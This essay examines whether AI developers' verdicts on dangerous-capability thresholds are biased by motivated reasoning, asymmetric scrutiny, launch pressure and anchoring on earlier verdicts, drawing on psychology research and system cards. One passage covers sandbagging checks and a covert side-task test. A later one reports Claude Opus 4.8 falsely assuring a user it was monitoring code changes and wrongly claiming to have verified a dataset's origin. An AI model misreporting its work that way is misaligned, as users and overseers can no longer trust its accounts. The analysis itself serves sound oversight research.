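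Motivated reasoning differs from lying because the person believes the conclusion. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) studied people who had ties to someone with a stake in their judgment. These ties shifted participants' public statements. They also shifted their private judgments, even when the researchers gave them clear incentives to be objective. People who were only saying what suited their side would be expected to drop the pretence in private. Moore and colleagues concluded that the participants believed their own biased assessments.

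By that standard, Anthropic's public statements about the pace of its research in the summer of 2026 look more like selective disclosure than motivated reasoning. The company's private estimate was less reassuring than its public statement. If people at the company had convinced themselves that the threshold was far away, one would expect the private estimate to be just as reassuring.

A careless tester may set too short a time limit and miss an ability, or misread a log and count a failed attempt as a success. More effort usually reduces such mistakes. It helps less when people have a directional goal, because they can use the extra effort to defend the answer they prefer.

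Someone who takes a calculated gamble can read the evidence correctly and still accept the risk. The threat of a penalty may deter a gambler or a liar but have very little effect on someone who is sincerely wrong.

People also have motives other than money. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the research since Kunda, suggests that the best predictor of motivated reasoning may be how much a question matters to a person's identity, though it notes that researchers have yet to establish whether this covers every case. Many people who test models for a living presumably see themselves as working for a responsible company. A finding that the company is about to release something dangerous would threaten that belief as well as the launch schedule.

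### Asymmetric scrutiny

Asymmetric scrutiny means examining unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence. The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez demonstrated it in their 1992 paper *Motivated Skepticism*. In one experiment, as summarised by the research blog Decision Science News, people judged a student by turning over cards with information about him. If they liked him, they kept turning over cards, hoping to find a reason to say something nice, but if they disliked him, they stopped after a few.

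Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes another of the experiments. Ditto and Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency, and asked them to put a drop of saliva on a test strip and wait. Some people believed a colour change would mean they were healthy, and others believed it would mean they were ill. The strip was ordinary paper, so its colour never changed. People for whom an unchanged strip was bad news waited longer before accepting the result.

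The bias was in when people stopped looking, so it could arise without anyone misreading a card or a strip. Such a bias can distort a verdict even if every individual check is honest. Suppose a test correctly flags a dangerous model 80% of the time, and a team reruns it after each unwelcome result, up to three runs in total, and accepts the first welcome one. If the runs are independent, the chance of clearing a dangerous model rises from 20% to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Each rerun may have a sensible justification, such as a software fault.

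Anthropic followed the same pattern when it followed up only on survey answers that implied higher risk from Claude Opus 4.6. But it also checked some of its reassuring results for that model because it was worried about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. According to system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 records from its dangerous-capability tests. An earlier Claude model graded each record for signs of refusal or deliberate inaccuracy, and a researcher reviewed the records it flagged. Anthropic also manually reviewed cases where scores had fallen sharply between earlier and later versions of the model.

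Low scores on tests of dangerous abilities favor a launch, so Anthropic was examining evidence it had reason to welcome. It found no explicit sandbagging, but warned that a sufficiently subtle kind could easily go undetected. It was less forthcoming about a test in which the model had to carry out a harmful side task without being detected. Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor in some conditions, and Anthropic was confident that the lower score was real. Mowshowitz complained that it did not explain why.

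### Prior beliefs as another explanation

It can be reasonable to examine surprising evidence harder. If a thermometer reads 30°C for a cheerful, talkative patient, a nurse will suspect that the thermometer is wrong, even with no preference about the result. A developer who rechecks an alarming test score may likewise just have good reason to think the model is not that capable.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that this possibility undermines many experiments on political bias. In one common design, researchers describe a study's methods identically to all participants but vary whether its conclusion favors the participant's party. In another, they vary which party endorses the same information. If participants judge the unwelcome version more harshly, researchers often infer that political desires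 caused the difference. Tappin and colleagues object that these designs vary more than whether the information is welcome. An unwelcome conclusion also tends to conflict with what a person already believes, and an accurate reasoner with no political desires might trust it less for that reason.

Kunda recalled that critics in the 1970s had already reinterpreted all the research on motivated reasoning in the same way, and that some theorists had come to doubt whether experiments could settle the dispute.

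Prior beliefs can justify checking some test results more carefully than others. Suppose a team thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model is over the threshold, and its test flags 90% of models that are over and 10% of those that are below. If the test flags the model, the probability of a false alarm is 0.095/0.14, or about 68%. If the test does not flag it, the probability that the model is over the threshold anyway is 0.005/0.86, or about 0.6%. A team that cared only about being right would therefore recheck a flag before it rechecked a negative result.

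But the team should also consider how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that wrongly clearing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Without a second look, the expected harm from accepting the flag is then equal to 0.68 false alarms, and the expected harm from accepting the clean result is 99 × 0.0058, or about 0.58. With these made-up figures, the two results deserve almost equal scrutiny. Prior beliefs can therefore excuse a team for questioning bad news, but they are a much weaker excuse for not questioning good news.

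Separating desires from beliefs requires measuring both. Hutmacher and colleagues describe Celniker and Ditto's 2024 experiment as a step toward doing so. Participants first stated whether they thought a policy worked (a belief) and whether they supported it (a preference). They then rated the methods of a fictitious study of the policy, some knowing its results and others not. Both beliefs and preferences contributed to the bias in the ratings.

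Even this does not fully separate the two, because people's support for a policy may be either a cause or a result of their belief that it works. Hutmacher and colleagues still consider the basic effect robust, since researchers have found it repeatedly with different materials and measures. They are much less sure which mental processes produce it in a given case. They also point out that using prior beliefs to judge new evidence is only as rational as the way the person acquired those beliefs. A team's confidence in a new model is therefore a poor defence of its judgment if that confidence comes from earlier verdicts it reached under the same pressure.

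An AI developer could run an equivalent of Celniker and Ditto's experiment by having staff write down the score they expect, and having some of them judge the quality of a test before they know the result. A cruder approach is to compare thresholds that impose heavy burdens on the developer when crossed with thresholds that impose light ones. If the wish to avoid these burdens drives the verdicts, developers should more readily admit that a model has crossed the less burdensome thresholds.

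Anthropic's record is slight evidence against motivated reasoning. The company judged Claude Opus 4.5 to be below AI R&D-4 even though crossing that threshold would have required little extra work, which fits a sincere belief that the model could not do a junior researcher's job. But this evidence is weak, because announcing that a model can replace researchers could have other drawbacks, such as alarming the public or inviting regulation.

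### Experts with a client or a deadline

Auditors are the usual test case for whether professionals resist these effects, because the company whose accounts they check also pays them. Moore and colleagues' finding is worrying for such arrangements because it suggests that a tie to an interested party can be enough to shift a judgment, even when the person has every incentive to get it right.

Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess offenders for the courts, provide a more direct comparison. In 2013 Daniel Murrie and his colleagues paid about a hundred of them to assess the same offenders from case files. The researchers led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give the offenders higher risk scores. The difference was larger on a psychopathy checklist that requires considerable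 judgment than on an instrument that relies mostly on facts such as age and criminal history.

This study largely avoids the objection about prior beliefs, because the experts were assigned to sides at random. It also fits Kunda's view that wishes matter more when the evidence leaves room for interpretation. A developer's own testers have a much longer relationship with their employer than an expert has with the client in a single case, and they may own shares in the company. But they can talk to colleagues whose job is to criticise the findings, a role Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team had for Opus 4.5. The forensic study does not show how much that helps.

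A deadline can distort judgment even if nobody prefers a particular answer. The US Food and Drug Administration has target dates for reviewing new drugs. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before these dates later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. Staff at the agency disputed the data behind the finding, and Carpenter's team defended it.

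Even if the pattern is real, its cause is uncertain. Reviewers may rush as the deadline approaches, but they may also take longest over the most doubtful drugs. In that case, more of the risky drugs would come up for a decision near the deadline even if the reviewers were careful. AI developers face a similar problem, since a model with worrying results is also the one whose assessment is most likely to run close to the launch date.

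Kunda cites experiments in which time pressure strengthened several biases, including the tendency to rely too much on first impressions, which makes it more plausible that haste does harm. She also reports that people who expected to justify their judgments to others reasoned more carefully if they were told this before they saw the evidence, but not if they were told afterwards. A launch date can therefore give people a reason to want a particular answer and also leave them less time to find out that it is wrong. Schedule pressure was also part of the history of NASA's space shuttle.

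### How much time testers have had

Reports of hurried testing at OpenAI go back at least to July 2024, when the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week before a planned launch. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers now had days to assess new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI denied cutting corners and said that automation had made its testing more efficient. The efficiency claim is plausible for tests that a computer can score, but less so for the open-ended work of finding out what a model can do with better tools or a persistent user.

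Outside testers of Claude Opus 4.6 also had little time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined an early version over three working days in February 2026. Mowshowitz thought this was enough only for limited automated tests. He noted that the institute seemed to have had only ten hours to manually test GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released around the same time.

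Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, did not reach a formal assessment of Opus 4.6. The model's outputs referred so often to the possibility that it was being tested that Apollo would have needed more time to interpret the results. Anthropic said it remained interested in outside testing with Apollo and others. Mowshowitz worried that this interest might extend only to testing that fits into three days.

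A tester who runs out of time is more likely to miss an ability than to report one the model lacks, so short access tends to produce results that favor launching, whether or not anyone intended it. None of this proves that either company wanted a reassuring answer from its testers. The developer may have given them little time because it finished the model late.

Less is public about testing times in late 2026. Anthropic's releases between September and November show how often it had to make new determinations about AI research and weapons, but not how long its staff had to make them. The company's planned share sale also gave its owners and many of its employees a further interest in its performance.

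Outside pressure to slow down was weak in February. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called Anthropic's process "objectively nuts" but saw practically no pressure on the company or its competitors to do anything differently. By the autumn there was at least some pressure to slow down. OpenAI had accepted monitoring that slowed its releases, and in November Amodei postponed the training of Anthropic's next models. Both decisions are hard to explain if companies always put launching first.

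### Verdicts that the published results did not support

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint was that the companies reported strong test results and then concluded that a model was safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

His clearest example is OpenAI's o3. The company said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, a capability that would have crossed its High threshold. It published results from four biology tests. OpenAI noted that the first was approaching saturation, and on the other three its models matched or substantially outperformed human experts. Stein-Perlman thought these results seemed, if anything, to suggest that o3 was dangerous. OpenAI did not explain why it thought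 otherwise or say what result would have changed its mind.

Stein-Perlman made similar objections to the other two companies. Google DeepMind judged Gemini 2.5 Pro to be below its weapons threshold but published only six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic said repeatedly that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but it could not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous. He points out that Sonnet 4 could therefore be less capable than Opus 4 and still be dangerous.

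He also argued that the companies' scores were too low because their testers did not draw out everything the models could do:

- On part of a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6. METR had previously got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic said that the two figures were not directly comparable.
- Meta used such poor methods on some cyberattack tests that other researchers raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. The model was not in fact dangerous, but Meta's reason for saying so was wrong.
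- Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, where it gave the model one attempt at each task. It later allowed several attempts and reported about 0.72.

If a model completes a task one time in ten and needs only one success to pass, it has a 10% chance of passing with one attempt and about a 65% chance with ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Anthropic had once planned to allow ten attempts, reasoning that developers could probably improve such a model quite easily. It later gave its models only one attempt on AI research tasks.

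All these choices made models look less capable, which may suggest motivated reasoning but isn't strong evidence of it.

Stein-Perlman calls the examples cherry-picked. Also, when missing tools or too few attempts distort a score, they almost always lower it, so even testers with no preferred result would mostly err towards low scores. A company that corrected only the errors that hurt it would be better evidence of a motive. Google DeepMind instead corrected an error that had helped it, replacing a reassuring score with an alarming one.

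Anthropic's treatment of one biology benchmark is harder to defend. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said the test was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, its report on the Claude 4 models neither repeated this claim nor mentioned that Anthropic had made it. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but it did not give one in the report.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) found similar gaps at eight companies. It was written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Anthropic reported ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini, but Ho and Berg could find none from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. They argued that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result means extra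 safety work. They accepted in part that companies may have a legitimate reason for secrecy, since details of the tests could help someone build a weapon, but noted that the reports also left out harmless details, such as the range of possible scores.

That omission made one of Anthropic's limits impossible to interpret. In a trial of how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon, participants with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic's limit for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement, or a score of 125%. If the scale ends at 100%, no model could reach that limit, though Anthropic did not use it to clear Claude Opus 4.

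### Determinations that went against a quick launch

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, the safeguards it requires for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but said it could not clearly rule it out, and called the step "precautionary and provisional".

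Anthropic could have made a respectable case against applying the safeguards. Most of the public biology benchmarks were saturated, so high scores on them were not very informative. Sceptics argued that making a bioweapon takes practical laboratory skill and expensive equipment, and the tests barely measured either. Ho and Berg agreed that the tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build such weapons, but they thought Anthropic was largely justified because the evidence did not rule this out either. On Kunda's account, a company that badly wanted to avoid the safeguards would have found enough justification in the sceptics' arguments.

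OpenAI also treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, as High in biology in July 2025. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and that September it found that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. These determinations rule out the simplest version of the motivated reasoning hypothesis, in which developers always find that a model is below the threshold.

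A developer may also have reasons to exaggerate a model's danger. A dangerous model is presumably also powerful, which may impress customers and investors. Warnings about danger can support regulations that large companies find easier to follow than small ones do. A company that declares a danger early is harder to blame if something goes wrong, and its staff can feel that they work somewhere responsible.

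These motives are real possibilities, but they are less convincing as a full explanation because the safeguards take staff and computing power, and a company could get publicity with much less of either. The suspicion would be stronger if a company publicized a danger and then did little about it.

### Whether crossings wait for safeguards

A subtler hypothesis is that developers declare a threshold crossed once they have the safeguards ready. Until then, a crossing would delay the launch, and they have a reason to read ambiguous results as reassuring. Afterwards, admitting it costs much less. The main determinations fit this idea to different degrees:

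| Date | Determination | Safeguards at the time | Fit with the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic cannot rule out that Claude Opus 4 needs ASL-3 | Active at release | Good |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology | Active at release | Good |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity | Active at release | Good |
| September 2026 | OpenAI finds GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity | OpenAI had already warned that this was possible | Unclear |
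| November 2026 | Anthropic meets its AI research threshold | Anthropic was still evaluating what followed | Poor |

The three cases that fit the hypothesis well are weaker evidence than they seem, because the dates would be the same if the hypothesis were false. Both companies promised to have safeguards in place before releasing such a model, and they usually publish their determinations at release. An honest developer that discovered a crossing early would therefore finish the safeguards, then announce the crossing and launch the model on the same day.

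The models that developers cleared just before a later model crossed a threshold are more informative. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI judged o3 to be on the cusp of the High threshold, despite its expert-level scores, and a few months later it treated ChatGPT agent as High. We would expect this sequence if the company had needed those months to prepare. But ChatGPT agent could also do more for a user than o3, so OpenAI may have judged it differently just because it was more capable.

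The Claude Sonnet 4 determination is contrary evidence. Anthropic assessed the model alongside Opus 4, when the ASL-3 protections were ready for use, and still found that it did not need them. Readiness alone was evidently not enough for Anthropic to conclude that a model had crossed the threshold. However, extending the safeguards to a second model would have added costs, which may still have influenced the decision.

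Anthropic's determination of 10 November 2026 is the clearest exception. The company later delayed training partly to improve its safeguards, so it had not waited for them to be ready before making the determination.

But the determination rested on expectations for future models and came a day after the release of Mythos 5.2, so it did not delay a launch. It also appeared in a prospectus, where misleading investors can have serious legal consequences, so its writers had an unusually strong reason to be accurate. The case fits a weaker hypothesis, that developers find it easier to admit a crossing when doing so does not delay the release of a finished model.

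Testing either version properly would require knowing, for each model, the day testers first thought it might be over the threshold and the day the safeguards were ready. The hypothesis would look strong if the first date regularly came long before the formal determination and the second just before it, a pattern that release dates alone cannot show.

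## Anchoring on the previous model's verdict

Even a developer with no interest in launching could recognise too late that a model has crossed a capability threshold, because its verdict on the previous model can act as an anchor. If that verdict was "below the threshold", anchoring and any wish to launch both bias the developer towards the same verdict on the new model.

### How a starting value affects an estimate

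People often estimate an unknown quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it. Tversky and Kahneman reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) that these adjustments are typically too small. Different starting values therefore produce different estimates, each biased towards its starting value.

In their best-known demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10, and 45 in the group that saw 65. The wheel clearly had nothing to do with the United Nations, and offering payment for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

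An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 in the group that saw the numbers in ascending order and 2,250 in the group that saw them in descending order, presumably because the first few multiplications give a much smaller result when the small numbers come first. The correct answer is 40,320. A developer's position is closer to this experiment than to the wheel, because the developer starts from its own earlier answer to a similar question.

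Psychologists have two main explanations for anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman proposed insufficient adjustment, in which people move away from the anchor in the right direction but stop too early. The other is selective accessibility, in which thinking about the anchor brings to mind facts consistent with it. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust from anchors in one direction, so the first explanation is in some doubt. If the second is right, a team that starts from "the last model was below the threshold" will find it easier to think of the new model's weaknesses than of its strengths. The search of memory is biased, as in Kunda's account, but by the earlier verdict rather than by a wish.

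Anchoring also affects experts. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) asked experienced legal professionals to decide on a sentence after considering a demand for a particular length. The demand affected their sentences even when it came from an irrelevant source, when they knew it was random, and when they had thrown the dice for it themselves. Expertise and experience made no difference to the effect. The study also supports selective accessibility, because arguments for guilt came to mind more easily after a high demand than after a low one.

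*Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, reports another experiment, in which judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand of 12 months for the identical crime. The difference in sentences was about 36% of the 22-month difference in demands. The wheel of fortune experiment gives about the same percentage (20 points out of 55), which is probably a coincidence but gives some idea of the size of the effect.

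Anchoring has replicated much better than many famous findings in psychology. The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 effect sizes and puts the average at 0.825 standard deviations. If estimates follow a normal distribution, the average person who saw a high anchor gives a higher answer than about 80% of the people who saw a low one. The effect remains large after correcting for extensive publication bias, but it varies greatly between studies. *Anchoring in Economics*, a smaller meta-analysis of 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept, found a moderate effect, weaker than the early experiments suggested.

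The blog post *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* concludes that merely seeing a number does not influence people's estimates of a quantity if they never compare the two, contrary to what some researchers had thought. A separate meta-analysis and new experiments by David Shanks and colleagues support this conclusion. It offers AI developers little reassurance, because they deliberately compare each new model with its predecessor in writing.

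It would also be hard to solve the problem by choosing assessors who resist anchors. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, by Röseler, Weber and colleagues, drew on more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that researchers cannot reliably measure how susceptible a particular person is.

In most of these experiments, individuals estimated a number shortly after seeing another number. A capability determination is a yes-or-no decision that a group makes with far more evidence and time. Anchoring probably still has some effect under those conditions, but the effect may not be 36%.

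### When the last verdict is good evidence

The previous model's verdict is legitimate evidence about the new model to the extent that the two models are similar and the verdict was sound, whereas a number from a wheel carries no information, so any influence it has is a mistake. If Anthropic carefully established last month that a model cannot replace its researchers, and the new model is a slightly improved version, it would be foolish to ignore that finding.

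A standard result in statistics shows how much weight it deserves. Suppose a developer has an estimate of the old model's ability, with an error variance of σ². It expects the new model to be more capable by an amount *g*, and the variance of that expectation is τ². The new tests have an error variance of *s*². If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best estimate of the new model's ability is

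*w* × (old estimate + *g*) + (1 − *w*) × new evidence, where *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + σ² + τ²).

The weight on the earlier verdict, *w*, should be small if that verdict was uncertain (a large σ²) or if the new model may differ a lot from the old one (a large τ²), and large if the new tests are uninformative (a large *s*²). Saturated tests are very uninformative, so saturation gives developers a good reason to rely on the earlier verdict. But if the tests were already near saturation when the developer judged the predecessor, σ² is large too, and the earlier verdict deserves less trust than it seems to.

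Anchoring can enter this formula in two places. A developer may give the past more weight than *w*, or it may leave out *g* and start from the old estimate as though it expected no progress. Because almost every model in this field is more capable than the last, leaving out *g* usually makes the starting estimate too low. This mistake is easy to overlook because "start from what we found last time" sounds like a neutral rule.

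The formula can't be used to audit a real determination, because nobody knows the variances. A more practical test is whether people who saw the same evidence without the earlier verdict would reach the same answer. That evidence has to include the old model's test results, any record of how people have used it, and what the developer knows about the differences between the models, so that only the verdict is withheld. A verdict summarizes evidence, so people who already have the evidence should learn very little from it. If it changes their answer substantially, it is acting as an anchor. Developers could run this test on themselves by blinding some of their assessors to the earlier verdict.

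The risk sections of the Claude system cards from May and July 2026 describe no such comparison, so they cannot prove that Anthropic was anchored, but they do show how much each determination relied on the earlier one.

### How a small bias becomes a late verdict

Even a modest pull towards the previous estimate is a problem, because it makes the new estimate too low, and the next estimate starts from that one and carries over part of its error.

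In an example with invented numbers, a developer assesses five successive models on a scale of dangerous ability with a threshold of 0.50. The new evidence about each model, taken alone, points to 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. The developer's first estimate is correct, but each later one is a weighted average of the previous estimate (60%) and the new evidence (40%).

| Model | New evidence points to | Developer's estimate | Verdict on the new evidence alone | Developer's verdict |
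|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Below | Below |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.26 | Below | Below |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.36 | Crossed | Below |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.47 | Crossed | Below |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Crossed | Crossed |

The third model reaches the threshold, but the developer does not report reaching it until the fifth, so it clears two dangerous models, the third and the fourth. Its estimate for the fourth is 0.47, so clearing that model would look like an honest near-threshold call. Each step is defensible on its own because the developer always raised its estimate towards the evidence.

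The gap between estimate and evidence eventually levels off. After each model it equals 0.6 × (the previous gap + 0.15), so it settles at 0.225, or one and a half models' worth of progress. In general, a weight of *w* on the past leads to a gap of *w*/(1 − *w*) models' worth of progress, so a weight of 80% would eventually leave the developer four models' worth of progress behind. If the developer gave the past a weight of only 36%, it would recognise the crossing one model late, at the fourth.

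All of this lag comes from leaving out *g*. If the developer added the expected gain of 0.15 to its previous estimate before averaging, it could keep the 60% weight and would be right every time. Real progress is less regular, though. After a sudden leap, a developer that expected only the usual gain would at first miss 60% of the unexpected part.

Such a lag is hard to detect from published estimates. Anthropic's estimates of how much AI was accelerating its progress rose during the autumn of 2026. Estimates that lagged behind the evidence would produce a smoothly rising series like this, but so would accurate measurements of a gradual rise. A better sign would be forecasts that repeatedly turn out too low, because a developer without this bias should forecast too high about as often as too low.

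### Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic's later rules on when to assess a model rely partly on earlier verdicts, as the 2025 policy did. Under the version in force in May 2026, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a new model's risks if the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It may still publish an analysis when the rule does not require one, as it did for Claude Opus 4.8.

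The Opus 4.8 determination shows comparison at its most reasonable. Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. Anthropic had already judged Mythos Preview to be below the thresholds for AI research and novel weapons. If Opus 4.8 is no more capable than Mythos Preview, and Mythos Preview is below the thresholds, then Opus 4.8 must be below them too. The argument is valid, so only its premises can be disputed.

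Anthropic supported the premise about AI research with its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, between Claude Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview at 158.3. Anthropic used only 11 evaluations for this, compared with 25 for earlier launches. It had cleared Mythos Preview because it saw no sustained doubling of progress due to AI and judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, and it wrote that both reasons "carry over directly". Anthropic stopped reporting its AI research tasks, which were largely saturated, and ran no new staff survey. Skipping the survey at least avoided the leading wording of the Opus 4.6 version, which may itself have anchored respondents.

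The main new evidence was five failures that staff had flagged in a sample of about 5,600 sessions with the model. In one, the model kept assuring a user that it was monitoring some code changes when nothing was monitoring them. After the user corrected it, the model wrote itself a rule about this and then broke the rule several times. In another, it claimed to have verified which model had produced a dataset, and was wrong. Anthropic reasonably said that it would not tolerate such behaviour from its staff.

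Five examples show that Opus 4.8 has serious weaknesses, but not how often these occur or whether they are becoming rarer. A search for failures will find some in any model, and probably in any researcher. Selective accessibility would predict this kind of evidence, since people who expect a model to fall short will think to look for ways it does. Anthropic acknowledged that the examples bear on only one of its two criteria, because a model with major weaknesses could still dramatically speed up research.

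On weapons, Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 only five automated tests of biological ability. For Mythos Preview, it had also run uplift trials and asked experts to try to get dangerous help from the model (red-teaming). Opus 4.8 scored lower than Mythos Preview on most of the five tests. On nine general tests of life science, it was worse on seven, equal on one and better on one. Its rank below Mythos Preview therefore seems well supported.

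Two of the dangerous-capability results did not fit this ranking, and Anthropic explained both:

- Opus 4.8 designed DNA that could get past commercial safety screening for seven of ten pathogens, while Mythos Preview managed none. Anthropic believed that its grading script had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview, and said it did not rely on this test for its determinations.
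- Opus 4.8 was slightly better at predicting how a set of RNA sequences would rank on an undisclosed measurement, with a correlation of 0.786 against 0.768. Anthropic then added an analysis of only the top 5% of sequences, where Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos Preview 0.214.

The second explanation is persuasive, because a designer would make only the most promising sequences, and Opus 4.8 was also worse at designing new ones. But Anthropic says it added the analysis after an unexpected result, and it describes no similar search for flaws in the results that agreed with the ranking. This may be another case of asymmetric scrutiny, though it could equally be the sensible habit of checking surprising results.

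The weapons threshold had also changed. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview on whether it could "significantly" help people make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. By the time of Opus 4.8, the threshold required more help from the model, which had to be able to replace scarce human experts, but less harm from the weapons, which needed only the potential to do harm comparable to COVID-19. Anthropic called this a clarification and believed that its earlier arguments would still work. It may be right, but a verdict under the old wording does not automatically settle whether a model meets the new threshold.

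### Claude Opus 5

Two months later, Anthropic used a similar argument for Claude Opus 5, but with a much smaller margin. It judged that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, and argued from this that the risk of the model acting against its makers' intentions had not increased. For AI research and weapons, it compared Opus 5 with Claude Mythos 5, which shared a system card with Fable 5.

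| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model compared with on AI research and weapons | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
| Capability index | 155.5, against 158.3 | 162.1, against 161.3 |
| Automated biology tests | Five, mostly lower scores | The same five, with equal or slightly higher scores overall |
| Expert red-teaming and uplift trials on weapons | None | None |
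| Automated AI research tasks | Not reported | Reported, but not relied on |
| Observed work | Failures from about 5,600 sessions | Daily use by staff; three runs of a protein-design project |

Opus 5 had the highest index score Anthropic had ever measured, although the two models' confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Anthropic treated it as a "non-frontier" model when calculating whether progress was accelerating, so its score could not affect the result. Including the score would probably have changed very little, because the difference was only 0.8 points. But Anthropic used a comparison that placed Opus 5 at or below the frontier to exclude the score that might have suggested otherwise.

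Anthropic cleared Opus 5 on AI research "on the same two grounds" as Mythos 5, after rechecking both. Staff had used the model extensively and did not think it could replace them. Internal measures of research speed, most of them unpublished, showed no jump when the model arrived. Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 on several of the old research tasks, and sped up the harder version of a language-model training task by a factor of 14.19, compared with 8.36 for Mythos 5. It did worse on a compiler task. These checks make it unlikely that Anthropic just copied the old verdict, though staff who knew that verdict supplied much of the new evidence.

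The weapons verdict is more questionable. Anthropic said it skipped red-teaming and uplift trials because Opus 5 did not push the frontier beyond Mythos 5. But on the automated tests Anthropic did run, Opus 5 performed as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. It scored 0.59 on a virology test, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5, and it matched or beat Mythos 5 in every version of a test of predicting whether modified virus shells will assemble properly. These scores alone give no reason to rank Opus 5 lower.

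Anthropic did so mainly because of a small experiment. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a project designing 30 proteins that bind one muscle-regulating protein but not a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, at different effort settings. One attempt produced 17 unranked designs after giving up on part of the goal. The other produced nothing and went silent for its last eight hours. In both, the model got stuck checking its own work.

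The experiment is relevant because inventing a weapon would also require long, open-ended work, and short tests may miss the ability to do it. Anthropic had also seen Opus 5 get stuck in this way on other tasks. But Mythos 5 had only one run and Opus 5 had two. If both models had the same chance *p* of succeeding, the probability of this exact result would be *p*(1 − *p*)², which is at most about 15%. A better prompt might also stop the excessive checking, in which case the failure is weak evidence of what a determined team could achieve with the model.

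This doesn't show that Opus 5 was over the threshold. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below it, and Opus 5 was at most slightly better. But being "at most slightly better" is a weaker premise than Anthropic had for Opus 4.8, because it no longer guarantees that the new model is also below the threshold. That depends on whether the improvement was smaller than Mythos 5's distance below the threshold, which Anthropic had not quantified.

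### Why "no big change from the last one" does not chain

If each model is only slightly more capable than the one before, the tenth can be far more capable than the first without anyone having seen a big change. For decades, US regulators have judged many medical devices by comparing them with earlier devices.

To bring a medical device to market through 510(k) clearance, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate (*Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*). The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an earlier device.

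*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such chain. The FDA cleared the DePuy ASR XL, part of an artificial hip, in July 2008 without a clinical study. Its ancestry went back more than five decades, through 95 devices, to three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976. Surgeons had abandoned all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hips.

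By 2010 a registry for England and Wales had reported that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that year. Ardaugh and colleagues thought that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, because the difference was visible in Australian data after only nine months.

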